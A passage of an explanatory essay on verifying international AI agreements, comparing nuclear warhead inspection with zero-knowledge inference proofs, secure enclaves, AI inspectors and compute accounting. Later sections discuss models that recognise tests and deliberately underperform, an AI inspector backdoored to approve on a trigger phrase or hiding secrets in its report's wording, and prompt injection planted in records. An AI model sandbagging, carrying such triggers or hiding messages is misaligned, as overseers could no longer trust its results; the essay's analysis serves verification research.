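The MIT method also reveals more than the Princeton one, because the inspector sees the whole scrambled spectrum. The inspector might be able to work out the warhead's thickness by comparing several energies. The host can put plates of undisclosed thickness in front of the warhead, so that the inspector learns at most the combined thickness of the warhead and plates.

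*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) later showed that a related method using neutrons was feasible and sensitive to both isotopes and shape. The physics is therefore reasonably well developed, but its use in a treaty is some way off. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants were still practising how to negotiate warhead inspections that protect classified information.

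### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most encouraging precedent for AI comes from the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the two missiles had the same first stage. The inspectors had one narrow question to answer, and the answer depended on how the warheads were arranged, which the Soviets could hardly change without changing the weapon.

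*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, published in June 2026, argues that AI has no equivalent to the physical signals that nuclear inspectors can measure against an objective standard. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as proof of how a model will behave.

A warhead's signature is useful because an object that matches it closely is probably the same weapon, and one that differs a lot probably is not. A model also has a signature of sorts, a hash that anyone with the file can compute, but it identifies the exact file rather than what the model can do. Rounding the model's numbers very slightly would produce a completely different hash and leave the model's abilities almost unchanged. Better instructions or a new tool could greatly increase what the model can do without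 changing the hash.

Copying is a bigger difficulty. A state that dismantles a genuine warhead under inspection has one warhead fewer, but a state that deletes a model may have an identical copy in another building. The nuclear protocols don't find hidden warheads either, and Glaser and Goldston set that problem aside. But a hidden warhead contains uranium or plutonium that somebody had to produce in a large plant, whereas a hidden model needs only storage until its owner wants to run it. The owner could also retrain an inspected model after the inspectors left, so a test result might be out of date within days.

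Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He argues that inspectors could concentrate on the specialised chips that large training runs need, much as nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. He thinks that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. This answer is plausible for future training runs but much weaker for a model that already exists, since running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it.

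An AI model is easier to check than a warhead in one respect, because its owner can run it thousands of times, whereas detonating a warhead to prove that it works destroys it. State A could put its submarine-finding model on a computer behind an information barrier. State B would supply sonar recordings of its own submarines, and a green light would mean the model had located a submarine to within ten kilometres.

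Both sides would then have the double trust problem. A would need to know that the computer could not send B a copy of the model, and B would need to know that the answers came from the model and not from someone transmitting them from outside. Secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor, are an attempt to meet both needs in hardware. B would also learn more from its lights than a nuclear inspector does, because each new recording would test the model on a different case, while a genuine warhead gives the same green light every time. After a few hundred recordings from different waters, B would have a fair idea of where its own submarines could hide.

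## Testing a hidden AI model with hidden test questions

State B would also worry about its recordings, because state A could use them to train a better submarine-finding model. A government institute has a similar problem when it wants to know whether a company's AI model could help someone build a weapon. The company won't hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with a copy could run the model and remove its safeguards. The institute also wants to keep its questions secret, because some may come from classified weapons work and because a list of questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon would show a reader which steps those are.

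The institute can test the model without having its weights by sending questions through the interface the company sells to customers, but the questions then arrive in readable form on computers the institute doesn't control. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that providers promise to delete such data but give users no evidence that their software does so. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some of them involving requests that were supposed to leave no record. The institute also can't be sure which model it tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a company served was the same one that had been evaluated.

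### How shared questions lose their value

Suppose a model can really answer 40 per cent of a test, but 30 per cent of the questions have leaked into its training data and it remembers all their answers. If the leaked questions are typical of the rest, its score will be

40 + 0.30 × 60 = 58 per cent

A better model that had never seen the questions could also score 58 per cent, so the score alone doesn't reveal the leak. The institute could write a second set of equally difficult questions and compare the model's scores on the two sets. With 200 questions in each set, a gap of 18 points would be hard to explain by chance. But if only 5 per cent of the questions had leaked, the gap would be about three points, which could easily occur by chance.

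A good test is expensive to write, so institutes would like to share it and use it on many companies' models, but each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each of ten recipients independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the questions, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. One leak onto the public internet may spoil the test for everybody, since many developers train on text from there. A developer that has seen the questions could also train its model to fail them.

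Researchers have proposed several ways to test a model without exchanging the secrets. They differ in who sees what:

| Design | Who sees the questions | Who sees the weights | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Institute and company | Company | Cryptography and the checking program |
| Secure enclave | Institute | Company | The processor and its maker |
| AI inspector | Institute and inspector | Company and inspector | The inspector's judgement and the computer it runs on |

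### Proving that a committed model gave the answers

In the cryptographic design, the company publishes a commitment to its weights and receives the questions. It returns the answers with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced them. The institute can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the company can't secretly use a different model for the test.

The difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each token, a word or piece of a word, and most of them belong to multiplications of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a method that reduces a whole matrix multiplication to one equation. Suppose the input is the row (2, 3) and the weights are the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The correct output is (17, 14). The prover commits to the output,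 and only then does somebody pick a random number *z*. If *z* is 10, the two sides of the equation are

17 + 14 × 10 = 157

2 × (1 + 4 × 10) + 3 × (5 + 2 × 10) = 157

A false output of (27, 13) would also give 157 on the first line, so it would pass. But if *z* were 7, the false output would give 118 on the first line while the second line would give 115, so it would fail. A real system picks *z* from such a large range that a false output has a negligible chance of passing. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the method reduces the number of conditions to prove from about a billion to about two million.

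Wang designed a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, but timed only some of its components. One step, which encodes the positions of words, took more than five hours to prove.

A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, and suggested that such proofs could help verify agreements to slow AI development. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the system processes about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, a high-end processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model.

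At that speed, a test of 200 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take about half an hour to prove. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check, so the institute would download 3.8 gigabytes and spend just under an hour checking. This seems practical for an occasional test. Doing it for all of a company's customers would take far too much computing, because proving uses at least 70 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

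By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question whose answer is a single letter. A written answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 such proofs, or more than two and a half hours of computing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that an optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. The published measurements also stop at 1,024 tokens, which is much too short for tests in which a model spends hours searching software for flaws.

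Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a complete reply and has handled sequences of 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that a company's secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. With one proof per question, that is enough for a hundred tests of 200 questions. Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

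| System | Largest model | Reported proving time | Keeps weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-DeepSeek | 671 billion parameters | Components only | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens in about 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |

All three systems prove how a converted model that uses whole numbers behaves, but companies normally run their models with rounded decimals. Solberg reports that FlashProve's converted model ranked a different next token first than the original did at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. For Sable the figure was 13.7 per cent. Test scores seem to change much less. Two models converted for Sable scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of mathematics problems. A proof about the converted model is therefore decent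 evidence of what the original can do, but it doesn't show that customers receive the same answers.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that this mismatch can leak information. An honest company could not prove an answer it gave a customer if the converted model would have answered differently. Whether a proof arrives therefore depends on the hidden calculations, so someone who sends enough requests and records which ones come back without a proof learns something about the model.

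Song's alternative checks random samples of the calculation as the company ran it. With the default settings, a company could falsify just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose this tolerance to catch a company that saves money by substituting a cheaper model. It is poorly suited to a test, where changing a single letter can make a right answer wrong. A stricter limit of 10 per cent would take more than six times as much computing and would still miss a change that small.

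None of these systems hides the questions from the company, which has to read them to run the model. The institute can wait until the company has committed to its weights before revealing the questions. The company then can't train that model on them, but the institute can't safely reuse them on the next one. This works for questions that are easy to replace, but not for classified ones.

The institute also has to trust the checking program. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. The running code could therefore still contain errors, like the ones Trail of Bits found in Google's checking program.

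### When an expert has to grade the answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice test, so a zero-knowledge proof can cover the score as well as the answers. But if the model describes a new way to make a toxin, a program may be unable to tell whether the method would work, so somebody has to ask a chemist or run an experiment.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proved that some checks that depend on an outside source of this kind cannot keep the underlying data hidden. One of its examples is a company that claims to have a secret molecule with certain properties. A buyer can confirm the claim in a laboratory, but only by giving the laboratory the molecule.

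The proof uses a simplified version of this problem, a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every laboratory test. Each entry is a random pass or fail, and anyone may look up any of them. The company claims to know a molecule that passes every test. The table is so large that nobody could find such a molecule by searching, and in more than a third of such tables none exists.

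Suppose that no molecule passes, and a dishonest company picks one at random and behaves as if it had passed. Its messages look the same as those of an honest company whose molecule did pass, so the buyer can tell the difference only by looking up the entries for that molecule. Any procedure that reliably catches the dishonest company must therefore lead the buyer to its molecule, and the same procedure will lead the buyer to an honest company's molecule.

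The result holds however long the buyer spends checking. It also covers debate, a proposed way to supervise AI in which two systems argue opposing sides before a judge. But it rules out only a method that works for every check of this kind. Real laboratory results are not random, and a zero-knowledge method may exist for a particular test.

Chiesa and colleagues also found that the problem can be avoided if the outside source signs its answers. The company sends the molecule to a laboratory, which returns each result with a digital signature. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed passing results for a hidden molecule, without the buyer ever contacting the laboratory. In an AI test, a chemist could similarly sign grades for the model's answers. The chemist would see the answers, and both sides would have to trust the chemist to grade honestly and protect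 the signing key.

### Putting both secrets in an enclave

A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can keep the questions from the company and the weights from the institute, because even the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read its contents. The processor also holds a signing key that its maker vouches for. It uses the key to produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. For a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, the procedure could go like this:

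1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, together with the standing instructions and settings that it uses for customers.
2. The institute publishes a commitment to its questions and answer key. Neither side can now adapt its secret to the other's.
3. Both sides read a short evaluation program, approve it and record its hash.
4. The processor loads the program into the enclave and signs an attestation containing the program's hash. Both sides check the hash and the signature.
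5. Each side sends its secret in encrypted form, so that only this enclave can open it.
6. The program confirms that both secrets match their commitments. It then gives the questions to the model and marks the answers.
7. The program releases one signed result, 124 correct answers out of 200, and erases everything else.
8. The institute publishes a score of 62 per cent next to the two commitments.

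If the enclave is secure, the signed result shows that the committed model scored 62 per cent on the committed questions. With 200 questions, chance alone could move the score by about seven points in either direction. Somebody still has to decide what the score means. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that verifying that a score is below an agreed limit does not establish that the limit addresses the danger.

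The company could also run its public service in enclaves to help show that the score applies to the model customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing the code and weights used in the test with those used in the public service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for protecting model weights and users' data while a model runs. When the test questions are hidden, the evaluator must also approve the program.

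The hardware is the weak point. Song notes that attestation shifts trust to the chipmaker's keys and internal software. Someone who extracted a processor's signing key could attest to a test that never took place and publish any score. Enclaves have also been vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secret data from signs such as timing or power use. The chipmaker could in principle build in a hidden way to read an enclave's contents.

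A company and an institute in the same country may accept these risks, since neither is likely to mount an expensive attack on a processor, but two rival states probably would not accept them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues think insecure chips may need replacing. State B would have particular reason to refuse if the processor came from a company in state A.

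Rivals could instead use a small group of computers that both guard. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes an auditing site that needs no mutually trusted chips. The site would use repeated calculation and cross-checks to expose false results, and physical monitoring and control of all outgoing information to prevent leaks. If each state supplied one of the computers and A altered a chip in its own to report a false score, that score would not match the one from B's computer. The plan is to replace the repeated calculations with zero-knowledge proofs once those become practical.

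### What repeated scores give away

Even a perfect enclave releases the score. A result with *N* possible values reveals at most log₂ *N* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A whole-number score from 0 to 200 has 201 possible values, so it reveals at most 7.7 bits, while a pass-or-fail result reveals at most one.

The leak grows if the institute can repeat the test with small changes. Suppose it replaces question 17 with a blank and runs the test again. The score falls from 124 to 123 if the model had answered question 17 correctly, and stays at 124 if it hadn't. After 200 such tests, the institute knows which questions the model can answer.

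Showing only a pass or fail barely slows this down. Suppose the pass mark is 100. The institute can blank questions until the model only just passes, and it needs at most eight tests to find this point if it halves the range each time. If it then blanks one more question, the model fails if it had answered that question correctly and still passes if it hadn't. Restoring the earlier blanked questions one at a time reveals the rest in a similar way. Finding out which questions the model answered correctly takes a little over 200 tests in total.

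The company can also use the score to learn about the questions, because its model reads them inside the enclave. It could train the model to answer normally if the test mentions a certain compound and to give nonsense if it doesn't. It could then infer from a very low score that the test didn't mention the compound, even though the enclave worked as both sides agreed. The company would be less tempted to do this if it had to serve the same model to its customers.

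Limiting the number of tests is the obvious protection, but a company that updates its model every month has a good reason to repeat them. The institute could instead commit to a pool of 5,000 questions and let the enclave draw 200 at random each time. Two scores for the same model would then typically differ by about ten questions. That variation would hide the effect of a single blank, but it would also hide a real improvement of five percentage points between two versions of the model. Enough repetitions would average out the randomness, so the parties would still need a limit on the number of tests.

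These calculations cover only what the scores alone reveal. Daley wants designers to test how much a verification system leaks when someone repeats queries and combines the results with other data. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that provides a method for measuring and reducing leakage, and applies it to six narrowly defined verification tasks. He doesn't think it settles his wider doubt about inspections between hostile states.

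### An AI system as the inspector

A fixed test covers only what its writers thought to ask. A good inspector would also follow up on a strange answer or read the company's training records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could do this work. The two sides would load the AI inspector and the secret material onto a sealed computer, let the inspector examine whatever it needed, and release only its verdict. They would then erase the inspector and everything it had read.

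The proposal calls this a way to verify complex properties in zero knowledge, and says it would require favourable developments in AI. "Zero knowledge" has a looser meaning here than in the sudoku proof. In that proof, anyone can calculate a dishonest prover's chance of success, which nobody can do for an AI inspector. The reliability of the inspector's verdict therefore depends on its judgement.

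The two sides would also have to agree on who builds the inspector. If A built it, A could train it to approve any model whose records contained a certain phrase, and B might never find that phrase by testing. The sides could build an inspector together, as Vaynman suggested for monitoring tools. Or each could bring its own and require both to approve, but then B's inspector would be reading A's secrets.

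B's inspector could hide some of those secrets in its report. If it could choose between two equally natural wordings in each of 40 sentences, the report could carry 40 hidden bits, enough to give a position anywhere on earth to within about 20 metres. An inspector limited to choosing one of four agreed verdicts would reveal at most two bits.

An inspector might also leak secrets by mistake. Chiesa and colleagues mention research in which a specially written email or web page tricked an AI assistant into revealing sensitive information. A company could plant similar text in its training records to make the inspector reveal the institute's questions or approve a dangerous model. Restricting the inspector to four verdicts would limit what leaked but wouldn't prevent a false approval.

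Testing the inspector beforehand can find such weaknesses but can't easily rule them out. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes showing that some prompt makes a system leak from showing that the chance of a leak stays below a limit for every prompt in a defined set. One successful attack is enough to show the first, but the second requires a guarantee for the whole set, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

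Because rivals would have so little assurance about the inspector itself, they would be wise to insist on a short list of possible verdicts. But a company told only "fail" would not know what to correct and could not show that the inspector had made a mistake.

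## Proving that a capability is absent or a limit has been kept

A "fail" is especially hard to interpret when both sides want that result. If a company says its model can't help anyone build a weapon, a test score of zero supports the claim, but a capable model would also score zero if the testers prompted it badly or if it deliberately underperformed. State B has the same problem if it wants assurance that state A has no submarine-finding model.

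Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, but it may have to hand over a lot of evidence, of several kinds, to show that it lacks one. A prover who gains from failing also has no reason to try hard, whereas Google had good reason to give its checking program the best circuit it could design.

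### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers ask a model to do a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* straight failures, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 straight failures.

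A limit of 1 per cent may not be very reassuring. A model that succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of failing all 300 attempts. Someone who could recognise a success and tried 1,000 times would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting one.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the testers made 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either can or can't do each task. They would have only ten independent observations, and could conclude at most that the model can do fewer than about 26 per cent of tasks of that kind.

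These limits apply only to the elicitation that the testers tried, meaning the prompts, tools and further training they used to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails 300 times on raw sonar recordings might often succeed once it can run a program that filters out noise, and a few hours of training on solved examples might help even more. The testers can't try every such improvement, and somebody may invent a better one the following month. Better elicitation also needs more access to the model. Further training, for example, usually requires the model's weights, so a stronger proof of absence tends to expose more of the secret.

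### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic also assumes that the model is trying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses what Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal states during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figures for three other recent Anthropic models were 32 to 36 per cent.

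As cheema complains, Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audits were also about conduct, so the 43 per cent doesn't measure how often a model hides an ability, but it can illustrate how much recognition would matter. If a model fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 43 per cent of 300 attempts, the other 171 still count, and the upper limit on its success rate rises only from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent of the attempts, only three count and the limit is 63 per cent. A test of this kind therefore becomes almost worthless only when the model recognises nearly every attempt.

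Testers could try to catch a model holding back by reading the text in which it plans its actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the unreleased models the institute tested.

A specialised model such as A's wouldn't need to recognise anything, because A could give the inspectors a poor version. The inspectors could train that version on solved examples to see whether it improved suspiciously fast, but they still wouldn't know whether A had a better one elsewhere.

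### Counting computers instead of capabilities

Even a flawless test of one model gives B no information about a second model that A never declared. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can give a credible account of what a known research team does, but will find it very hard to show that no other team exists.

Verifiers therefore usually look at what a capability is made from. For AI this mainly means the specialised chips that Baker compared to uranium and plutonium, because a state has a limited number of them. Suppose A's chips can do 1,000 units of computing in a month, and inspectors can account for 970. Anything else A did on those chips that month can't have used more than 30 units.

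This argument fails if A has secret chips. Others may still be able to estimate how many, because A can't use the same money and skilled workers for both known and secret chip production.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the declared computing happen as declared? Did it follow the rules? Did known data centres do any other large-scale computing? Are there any hidden data centres? A cheater will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the whole system would catch a cheater only about 20 per cent of the time.

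### Checking one declared training run

Suppose A declares that it trained a general-purpose model on 10,000 chips for 90 days and used no sonar recordings. B's inspectors could check this in four steps, each of which would reveal something about A:

1. *Count the chips.* A lists its AI chips, and the inspectors look for a random sample of them at their declared locations. If 1 per cent are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. B learns where A's data centres are and how large they are. Baker and colleagues think states could tolerate this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on their chips to object, because the list could help an enemy plan an attack. They suggest research into data centres built in containers, which A could move to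 undisclosed places and still let inspectors monitor.
2. *Collect signed records.* A's chips run only approved system software, which signs a record linking the trained model to its code and data. B must also be sure that A can't delete a record or avoid making one. The code, data and weights are among A's most valuable secrets, so a program in a secure enclave would have to examine them and release only a pass or a fail. If B saw the records themselves, it might also learn when A trained models and for how long.
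3. *Recompute samples.* The inspectors choose parts of the training run at random and repeat them on chips they trust, to see whether they get roughly the same results. If A divided the run into 1,000 parts and falsified 50, repeating 60 would give a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. The computers doing this need A's actual code, data and weights. B would supply and operate them, while A would guard the building and control what information left it.
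4. *Inspect on suspicion.* Satellite images or a supplier's records might suggest that A has a data centre it didn't declare. In a challenge inspection, the inspectors visit the site to find out. They will also see whatever else is there, which could be a naval headquarters, and A may refuse for the same reason that Iraq kept inspectors out of Saddam's palaces.

The third step is less certain than it appears from the sampling arithmetic, because a prover might be able to present plausible results that it never computed. Researchers still need to develop better tests for this. Baker and colleagues treat the fourth step as a supplement to other methods, because visits may miss computers that a state has hidden well or spread over many small sites. They suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, the verifier ask for clarification before demanding a focused investigation or more intrusive access.

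### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues don't expect any one method to be good enough for rival states. They propose six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions if states built it fully:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records signed by the chips | The chips may not be secure |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
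| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings, with recomputation | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Security features in the chips would give the most detailed view of what A computed, but they have a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features made by Intel and its competitor AMD. A flaw in the hardware often can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

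States could instead add separate devices to the chips they already have. Harack and colleagues think these might take as little as several months to design, build and install. But A would worry that a device from B was spying on its computers or could sabotage them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, keep the devices off the internet, and let the host take a random sample apart. A network tap is also useful only if the data between chips is unencrypted or A shares the key.

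The last three layers need no new technology, so states could set them up much sooner. They depend on how many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and the lists left out many others who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that the number could fall as AI takes over more of the work. A model for finding submarines might need only a small, carefully chosen team from the start.

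Such a team would also weaken the case for combining layers. If three layers each miss 30 per cent of violations independently, together they will miss only 2.7 per cent. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies may all fail because the same few people keep quiet, and the chance of missing a violation could then stay close to 30 per cent. A technical layer is a better complement to a human one, provided that the people who run the equipment are not all in on the secret.

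None of the technical layers is ready for use between rivals. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort if governments paid for it.

### What a power meter can show

The sensor layer depends on inspectors being able to estimate how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined how well inspectors could do this from electricity use alone. They calculated how much undeclared computing a chip could do before it used more energy than the declared work could explain.

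In simplified form, a meter records

total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

where the overhead is what the machine uses even when it isn't computing. To work out the number of operations, the inspector has to know the other two quantities. Kimpson and colleagues measured both on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. They ran the same kind of calculation under 60 combinations of conditions, and the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of the variation came from the format in which the chip stored its numbers. When they held the format fixed at the one they used for declared work, the highest value was still twice the lowest. The overhead could vary by about 41 watts.

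A trustworthy meter, combined with confirmation of the declared work and its number format, can't rule out undeclared computing equal to as much as 1.16 times the declared work the machine could do running at full capacity throughout. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip does some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind.

The 1.16 is an upper limit, which combines the least favourable value of each measurement, and those values might never occur together. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues showed that at least 0.41 of a machine's capacity could go unnoticed. More information would help the inspector considerably:

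| What the inspector knows or assumes, each line added to those above | Upper limit on undeclared computing |
|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, found by repeating it | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as a language-model calculation they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 |

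The limit falls to 0.34 only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody yet has a usable way to check that on a rival's machine. Without it, the limit stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the inspector's own hardware uses almost the same energy as A's. The last two lines depend on assumptions about what the undeclared work is, which the inspector can't observe. The 0.059 is therefore a best case, and a figure near 1 is more realistic for now.

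All the measurements came from one model of chip and its built-in energy counter. A real inspector would use an external meter, which would also pick up cooling and other equipment, and would have to monitor thousands of chips at once. Kimpson and colleagues don't give a figure for a whole data centre. Their results still weaken the case for using the sensor layer as a stand-alone check, though Baker and colleagues had already said that it suits agreements that allow a wide margin of error.

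A total energy reading reveals little about A beyond how heavily it uses its machines. Other sensors could narrow the margin, and an antenna beside the machines might show the clock speed. But Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the structure of an AI model from a chip's magnetic emissions, so a more informative sensor could also reveal part of A's design. Daley warns that better analysis can make agreement harder because of effects like this.

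### What limits on computing miss

Even if inspectors could measure computing perfectly, a limit on it would be only a rough substitute for a limit on capabilities. Between 2023 and 2025, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every year, then in a little over three years developers will need only about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that threshold, to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today.

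Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold a capability back indefinitely. They think verification should concentrate on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before many others can copy those capabilities. If governments needed more time, they could also limit the production of chips and perhaps large experiments on algorithms. This approach is reasonable for a capability that spreads slowly and can be defended against. It helps B much less, because B's submarines could be in danger as soon as one rival has the model.

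A limit on training also does not cover the computing that people do when they use a model. A developer can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. Harack and colleagues note that this computing has become more important. A rule could cover it, since signed records can link an answer to the model and the request that produced it. But checking those records would bring inspectors much closer to seeing what A's companies, citizens and spies ask their models to do.

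An organisation might also split a large job into many small ones that each stay below the limit. Harack and colleagues reply that inspectors could check small jobs at random. If they checked 1 per cent of these jobs, the chance of missing every piece of a training run split into 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. This assumes inspectors would recognise a piece when they saw one.

Small military models are the hardest to rule out. Suppose the submarine-finding model needs only 64 chips for two weeks, or 896 chip-days. The declared training run used 900,000 chip-days. Even if the best-case figure of 0.059 applied to the whole data centre, the inspectors could not account for about 53,000 chip-days, enough to train the submarine model 59 times. Baker and colleagues exclude such projects from their proposal, which covers the use of thousands of chips for several months.

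Lowering the threshold to catch a 64-chip project would also cover universities and ordinary businesses and require far more inspections. Inspectors could look for the training data instead, since a navy can't train on sonar recordings it doesn't have. But navies have other good reasons to keep them, and A could hardly prove that it had made no extra copies. For a model like this, B would probably learn more from its own spies than from any inspection A would accept.

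### Inspecting weapons that use AI

When a model controls a weapon, inspectors can examine the weapon. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) asks whether AI could make a military drone fire, which is a narrower question than whether the drone contains AI. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of a drone's software to answer this, since any part they didn't see could hide a program that controls the weapon, but no armed force is likely to allow such access.

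Mittelsteadt proposes dividing the drone's systems into two kinds of zone. The inspectors may examine verification zones, such as the system that releases the weapon, but not quarantine zones, which could hold the operating system and navigation software. They assume that quarantine zones contain AI, and they trace where the release system gets its instructions. The drone passes if an order to fire can come only from a human operator through parts the inspectors have examined, and fails if one can come from a quarantine zone.

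A software checkpoint between the zones could let the navigation system send target coordinates but block any order to fire. Inspectors would have to understand only this short program and the release system. The state would still reveal how its weapon receives commands, which could help an enemy interfere with them. It would also probably have to redesign drones whose systems are closely connected. Passing the inspection would show that a person had to give the order to fire, but that person might still approve every target the AI suggested without looking.

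A simpler inspection looks for the specialised chips that run AI quickly. It reveals less because the inspectors don't read code. But Mittelsteadt warns that a small drone may be able to run AI on an ordinary processor, so finding no AI chip doesn't prove that AI is absent. He recommends this check as a first step to decide which systems to inspect more closely.

The owner could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. The inspectors could detect this by recording a hash of the code and comparing it with a new hash at the next visit, although every harmless update would then call for another inspection. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that learns the normal pattern of a drone's electromagnetic emissions and reports any departure from it. A similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time in research funded by the US defence research agency DARPA.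 The method may do worse in the field, where worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming can alter the pattern.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking weapons after their use, using sealed records showing that a person had authorised each attack. Such a system could use the commitments described earlier. The weapon would record what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when. The state would keep the record and promptly send a hash of it to an international body. If somebody later alleged that a machine had chosen the target by itself, the state would open only that record, and investigators would compare it with the hash.

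An attack with no matching hash would be suspicious. But the record could have been false from the start, so inspectors would need some assurance about the recording equipment. The number and timing of the hashes could also reveal how often a state used its weapons, unless it sent them in fixed-size batches at regular intervals.

Mittelsteadt's inspections could find a forbidden design before anyone used it. Sealed records would provide evidence only after an attack, but they would cover what happened in combat, when the software might differ from the version inspectors saw. Neither method would let B find out whether A has a submarine-finding model, which could run on a computer ashore and pass its results to human commanders. If A sank one of B's submarines, a sealed record could show that an officer gave the order. It might also show how A found the submarine, which would give A a strong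 reason not to open it.

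## Relying on the word of those who have seen the secret

State A might refuse to open such a record to international investigators but show it to an ally, which could then tell other governments what it contained. Without seeing the evidence themselves, those governments would have to decide whether the ally was honest and knew enough to spot a forgery. States often handle secret evidence this way because they can start at once and need no special equipment.

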